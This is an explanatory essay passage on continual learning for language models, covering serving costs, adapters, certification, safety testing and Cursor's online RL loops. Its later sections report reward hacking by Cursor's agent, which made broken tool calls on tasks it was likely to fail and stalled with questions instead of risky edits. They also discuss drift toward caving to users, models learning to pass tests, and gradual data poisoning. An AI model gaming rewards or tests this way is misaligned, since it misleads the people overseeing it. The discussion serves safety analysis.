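The systems that learn continuously as they read have not been shown to keep what they learn from one job to the next, and the methods that do retain what they learn work in separate sessions. Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of in-context learning because its knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed".

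The resets are partly a choice, since the documents in a training set are unrelated and there is no reason to carry changes from one to the next. A company's emails are more like one continuous stream, and Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot that improved much more when its developers did not reset it. But nobody knows whether the updates would stay useful for long enough. A text of 128,000 tokens involves about 128 updates. Several months of office work might fill 40 million tokens, which would involve about 40,000 updates, and starting weights that suit 128 updates may not suit 40,000.

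### Whether these models are still language models

These models count as language models by the definitions used in this debate. The model with end-to-end test-time training is a transformer with a short attention window that writes one token at a time and uses next-token prediction in both loops. Hope-Attention began as Llama. These experiments refute the architecture claim if it means that such models cannot learn usefully by changing their weights. The full claim is that they cannot become reliable continual learners, and no system here has met all the requirements for that.

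The experiments also bear on Sutton's objection that a language model makes no real prediction about a user's reply, because no reply changes the model. With test-time training, a surprising reply does change the weights. This does not answer his objection about goals, however. If a client keeps writing "No, that's wrong again", the update makes the model better at predicting complaints, but nothing in the update rule improves its work. To learn from the complaint, the model would need a reward, or a teacher with access to the correction, as in self-distillation.

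A sceptic can answer that these systems are the new paradigm the sceptics were asking for. Javed wants developers to train models from the start with algorithms that learn how to learn, and the outer loop is a step in that direction. If a model of this kind did a job that frozen models with notes could not, the result would support Sutton and Javed on the frozen-core claim but refute the architecture claim. The converted Llama models count against Javed's view that retrofitting is not worthwhile, though only on small tests.

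The boundary between frozen and changing models is also less sharp than either side suggests. If the memory in a system like Titans is a single matrix M, and the rule has no carry-over and no forgetting, the update becomes

M ← M − η (M k − v) kᵀ

with any constant factor absorbed into η. Tandon and colleagues note that this is the rule in DeltaNet, a design that engineers usually describe as a cheaper form of attention. Qwen3.5, the model in the self-rewriting study, uses a version of it in some of its layers. Yet people call Qwen3.5 a frozen model, because M starts afresh with each context. It is a small modern case of what Cotter and Conwell proved possible in 1990, one network's weights held in the activity of another. Whether a changing number counts as a weight therefore matters less than how long the change lasts and how much it can hold.

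Byrnes sets these methods aside for a different reason. When a reader of his post suggested a loop in which a model learns something in context and then trains on it, he replied that such a system might work, but that the learning would come from the code that gathers data and runs gradient descent. Its success would therefore not contradict his argument about imitation. This position is consistent, but it also means that his argument does not support the architecture claim. Self-rewriting fits his description less well because the model's own reasoning chose the changes, although those changes were repairs and introduced no new ideas.

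Another reader offered Byrnes Doc-to-LoRA as a sign of progress. Byrnes called it a cool idea but did not accept it as "real" continual learning, by which he means continually building new concepts on top of earlier ones, without any example to copy. The reader replied that this objection is about whether models understand anything, frozen or not. If a continual learner ever gained such understanding, its developer could freeze a copy, and the frozen copy would have it too. The copy would keep what the learner understood at that moment but would stop building on it, and Byrnes is asking about that continued growth. A developer could test these systems with his linear algebra experiment by comparing a frozen model that reads the textbooks with one that also trains on them chapter by chapter. None of the results above comes from a test like that.

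### Use in leading models

No leading AI company has announced a general-purpose model that keeps updating its own weights as customers use it. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described freezing weights as normal practice. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans, but not that Google plans to do this.

The best-known leading system to use test-time training is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It trained on each hard problem as it encountered it. According to Tandon and colleagues, a language model first generated easier versions of the problem, and the system then practised on them by reinforcement learning. A proof checker verified each attempt, which provided the reward that Sutton asks for. A delivery planner has no such checker.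 A company that let her assistant update itself would also have to store and run a separate set of changed weights for her.

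## Why companies keep deployed models frozen

A company could already give every delivery planner her own set of changing weights. As defenders of language models say, the leading companies all choose not to, but they have reasons related to cost, testing and data. Cost is probably the easiest of these to overcome.

### One copy of the weights, many users

A chip has to read every weight of an ordinary model from memory to write one token. *Inference / Batching* points out that this read takes the same time whether one conversation is waiting or 32 are. Companies therefore group requests from many users into a batch and read each weight once for all of them.

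Hardware that reads 6.7 TB a second needs about 8 milliseconds to read the 54 GB of weights in a 27-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits. Each pass through the weights produces one token per user, so a lone user could get about 124 tokens a second. If 100 users shared each pass and the hardware had nothing else to read, each would still get about 124, for a total of about 12,400 tokens a second. But imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* notes that the hardware also has to read each user's stored activations separately. These add up when there are many users or long contexts. At 0.25 GB each, 100 users would add 25 GB to every pass, and the total would fall to about 8,500 tokens a second.

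Batches can grow until arithmetic, and not memory, becomes the limit. Each weight takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so, leaving stored activations aside, the limit is at about

tokens at once = computing speed × bytes per weight / (2 × memory speed)

For hardware that does 3,958 trillion operations a second, with the same memory speed and one byte per weight, *Inference Arithmetic* gets 295 tokens.

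Personal weights remove this saving. If each of the 100 users has a separate copy, the hardware has to read 5.4 TB to give everyone one token. Each user then waits 0.8 seconds per token, or the company buys many times as much hardware.

A million personal copies, at 54 GB each, would take up 54 petabytes. Storing them is a smaller problem than loading them, since many phones hold more than 54 GB. A chip can't use the weights until they are in its own fast memory, and loading one user's copy over a 50 GB-per-second link takes more than a second.

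These costs apply to weights that only one person uses. A firm with several hundred people working at once could fill batches with its own requests, so a separately updated copy for each large customer would waste far less hardware capacity.

### Adapters on a shared model

LoRA adapters avoid most of the cost because the large matrix stays the same for everyone. For user u, a layer computes

y = Wx + Bᵤ(Aᵤx)

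The hardware computes Wx for the whole batch together, then adds the small correction from each user's adapter. At 100 MB each, a million adapters take up 100 TB, while a million copies of the model would take up 540 times as much.

Users can share one model only if their adapters stay separate from its weights, W. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) explains that merging an adapter into W produces a different model for each user. If the model stores each weight in only a few bits, rounding after the merge can also erase a small update.

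Whether 100 MB is realistic depends on the model and on the adapter's rank, which sets how much the adapter can change the model. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for adapters of rank 64. The last column shows those sizes multiplied by a million.

| Model | Size of model | One adapter | Adapters that fit in 100 GB | A million adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 | 210 TB |
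| Qwen3, 32 billion | 65 GB | 0.70 GB | 142 | 700 TB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 | 1,690 TB |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, with 128 experts | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 | 6,180 TB |

For the 32-billion-weight model, a 100 MB adapter would have a rank of about 9. The last two models are mixtures of experts, which divide many layers into parts and use only a few parts for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but each part needs its own piece of the adapter. In the last row, one adapter is a tenth the size of the whole model.

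If a user's adapter is not in the chip's memory, the request has to wait. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight GPUs. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for a first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. They then moved the adapters to a separate server shared by several copies of the model, which roughly tripled the number of requests the system could handle on time.

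Even an adapter that is already loaded slows the model down. Tran and Yu found that, for one user of an eight-billion-weight model, a rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time with 16-bit weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. The percentage grew because the adapter's small calculations took about as long in each case while the rest of the work got faster. Their software avoids most of the delay by doing part of the adapter's work while the main weights are still loading.

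*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by dropping the adapter partway through an answer and finishing with the shared model. The system handled up to three times as many requests, with an average relative loss of 2.89% in accuracy. This method might suit an adapter that sets the general approach to a task better than one that stores a fact such as the closing time in Leeds, which the planner may need in the last line of a schedule, after the adapter has been dropped.

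Engineers are quickly reducing all of these costs. Training is also getting cheaper. Tran and Yu trained an adapter for a 27-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB GPU, which is too small to hold the model's weights at 16-bit precision.

An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, and better software will not change that. IT之家 reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models within three days in the first days of September 2026, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the companies were all speeding up. Frequent releases are a slow kind of learning, but each one would make every user's adapter obsolete. The company would have to keep the data behind each adapter and use it to train a new one. A planner's written notes, by contrast, would work with the new model the same day.

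### What a safety test describes

Before a release, the developer and outside testers examine one fixed set of weights. They measure its abilities, try to provoke harmful answers and write reports. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that these reports rely on the model behaving the same way for every user and at every later date. They write that testers would ideally retest a learning system after each change, but that this is infeasible when changes are frequent and differ between users. If a set of tests took one GPU an hour, testing a million personal models daily would require about 42,000 GPUs running constantly.

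The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a tested model could go wrong without anyone attacking it. When a programming assistant refuses a request, users may reply, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant trains on whatever satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when they push back, and after six months the original report on its refusals is wrong. Repeating the tests might not help, because the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them.

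There is some evidence that harmless training can weaken safety. The site AI Engineer recounts an October 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model on benign data, and both then did worse on tests of harmful requests. These were single rounds of training on models that are now old, so they provide little evidence of how such damage would build up over repeated training. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a stranger side effect, in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it talk about goblins more often.

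Freezing the weights does not fully solve the problem because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, products that save notes between sessions already behave differently for different users. The Oxford initiative replies that a person can find and delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. It suggests three measures, none of which is a finished method: limits on how far a model may drift before testers must examine it again, logs of what it learned, and a fixed part of the network for safety behaviour.

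### Updates that leave the released file intact

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of continual learning in deployed products is lost certification, not computing time. A released file accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to its exact bits. Ordinary training produces a different file, so the company has to repeat this work.

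Their method uses the gaps left by rounding. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so each value stands for a whole interval. If the values were 0.1 apart, a stored 0.3 would stand for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. Training could move the weight to 0.33, and rounding would still return 0.3. Liu and colleagues compute the weights in use as

W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s BA)

where Ŵ holds the released weights, M is how far each one can move before it nears the edge of its interval, s is a fixed number, and B and A are thin matrices like those of a LoRA adapter. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight out of its interval, apart from rare numerical errors. For a 27-billion-weight model, the released file stays at 12.2 GB and the update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB. Deleting the second file restores the original model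 exactly.

On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, this method stored between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts, but the room for learning shrinks with use. In the smaller models, each update used about 20% of the remaining room, so only about a tenth would be left after ten updates. The developer then has to round the weights again and issue a new file, which restores the room but requires new certification. Each new file lowered scores on general tests by an average of 0.80 points. An eight-billion-weight model that learned six tasks this way kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but by the end it learned new tasks only about half as well.

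Liu and colleagues concede that the original tests do not apply to the updated model, because it behaves differently. Keeping weight changes small does not guarantee a working model. When they forced the weights from one failed training run back inside the intervals, the model was still useless. They also acknowledge that an ordinary adapter in a separate file leaves the released weights unchanged too. Their method adds a limit on how far each weight can drift, and it reduced forgetting compared with such adapters in 16 runs. It therefore gives testers a fixed reference and an easy way to return to the original model, but they still have to test the model that users actually get. Liu and colleagues have not yet worked out how to run the updated model as efficiently as the 4-bit original.

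### What a conversation can teach

A model that keeps learning after deployment would train on whatever users supply, not just on data its developer chose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a model learning on the job may be rewarded for it. People who are paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and a model that trains on sales results might learn to manipulate customers. In remarks quoted by Transformer, Nathan Lambert, who doubts that continual learning is needed, warns that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company-owned AI system could have dystopian results. He says that on the present path he would rather the public were not offered continual learning.

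Deliberate poisoning is also harder to stop when a model learns continually. Someone who fine-tunes a model through a company's service today submits a whole dataset, which the company can filter before training. An attacker could feed such a model the same examples one at a time over several weeks, and each might look harmless on its own.

Training a deployed model on customers' data can expose private information. If many firms' data trains the same weights, a delivery company's prices could turn up in an answer to its competitor. Giving each customer a separate adapter prevents this, but it costs more and leaves each adapter with only one customer's data to learn from.

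That data is often hard to interpret. Suppose the planner reads a proposed schedule, writes "fine" and closes the window. She may be satisfied, or she may have given up and decided to write the schedule herself. If a van arrives late two days later, the cause could be the schedule, the driver or the traffic. GitHub had a related problem when it trained a model to suggest code edits. A small set of carefully collected editing sessions from its own volunteers produced better models than a larger set of less curated data.

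### Cursor's update loop

Cursor, the code editor that Javed mentions, is the clearest exception to frozen models. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model on these choices. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

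0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Training then follows the policy gradient,

∇J = E[ r ∇ log π(a | s) ]

which makes an action a more probable in state s when its reward r is positive and less probable when it is negative. The average has to be over actions of the current model, so after each update Cursor needs new data. It releases the updated model to users, collects their responses and trains again. One cycle takes one and a half to two hours, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

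The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, or 38%. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to come from the model learning to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected.

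*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Cursor's programming agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's code stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The agent also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls, so the agent learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

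Cursor tests every new version of the agent for lost abilities before releasing it, so users always work with fixed, tested weights. This weakens the claim that certification must be the main obstacle, at least for products for which automatic tests are enough. A bad suggestion in a code editor also does little harm, because the programmer can ignore it.

Javed's objection, that pooled updates cannot teach his own copy something only he needs, applies to both loops. He adds that most uses supply only a single stream of data, not the large batches that Cursor relies on. With a single stream, comparing two versions of a model takes much longer. Telling an acceptance rate of 26% from one of 25% with reasonable confidence takes about 15,000 suggestions from each version, or 30,000 in total. Cursor could collect those within minutes, even if only one request in a hundred led to a suggestion, but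 a programmer who sees 100 suggestions a day would need 300 days.

Cursor is exploring a middle course, with versions of its agent for particular organisations. A firm with 1,000 programmers would produce enough data for the same comparison in less than a day, and its version could learn the firm's coding habits, though still not one person's. This would be harder at the delivery planner's firm, which might have five planners, no accept key and a long wait before anyone knows whether a schedule worked.

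### How OpenAI handles a model that misbehaves

Recent statements from OpenAI show how much a leading company relies on keeping training separate from use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, once staff began using it, failed in ways earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it strengthened its safeguards.

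When all users share one set of weights, OpenAI can fix a problem once for everyone. If a million customers each had an adapter trained on their own work, the company would also have to check whether the fix still worked with each adapter. It could switch off all the adapters in an emergency, but customers would then lose everything their models had learned from that work.
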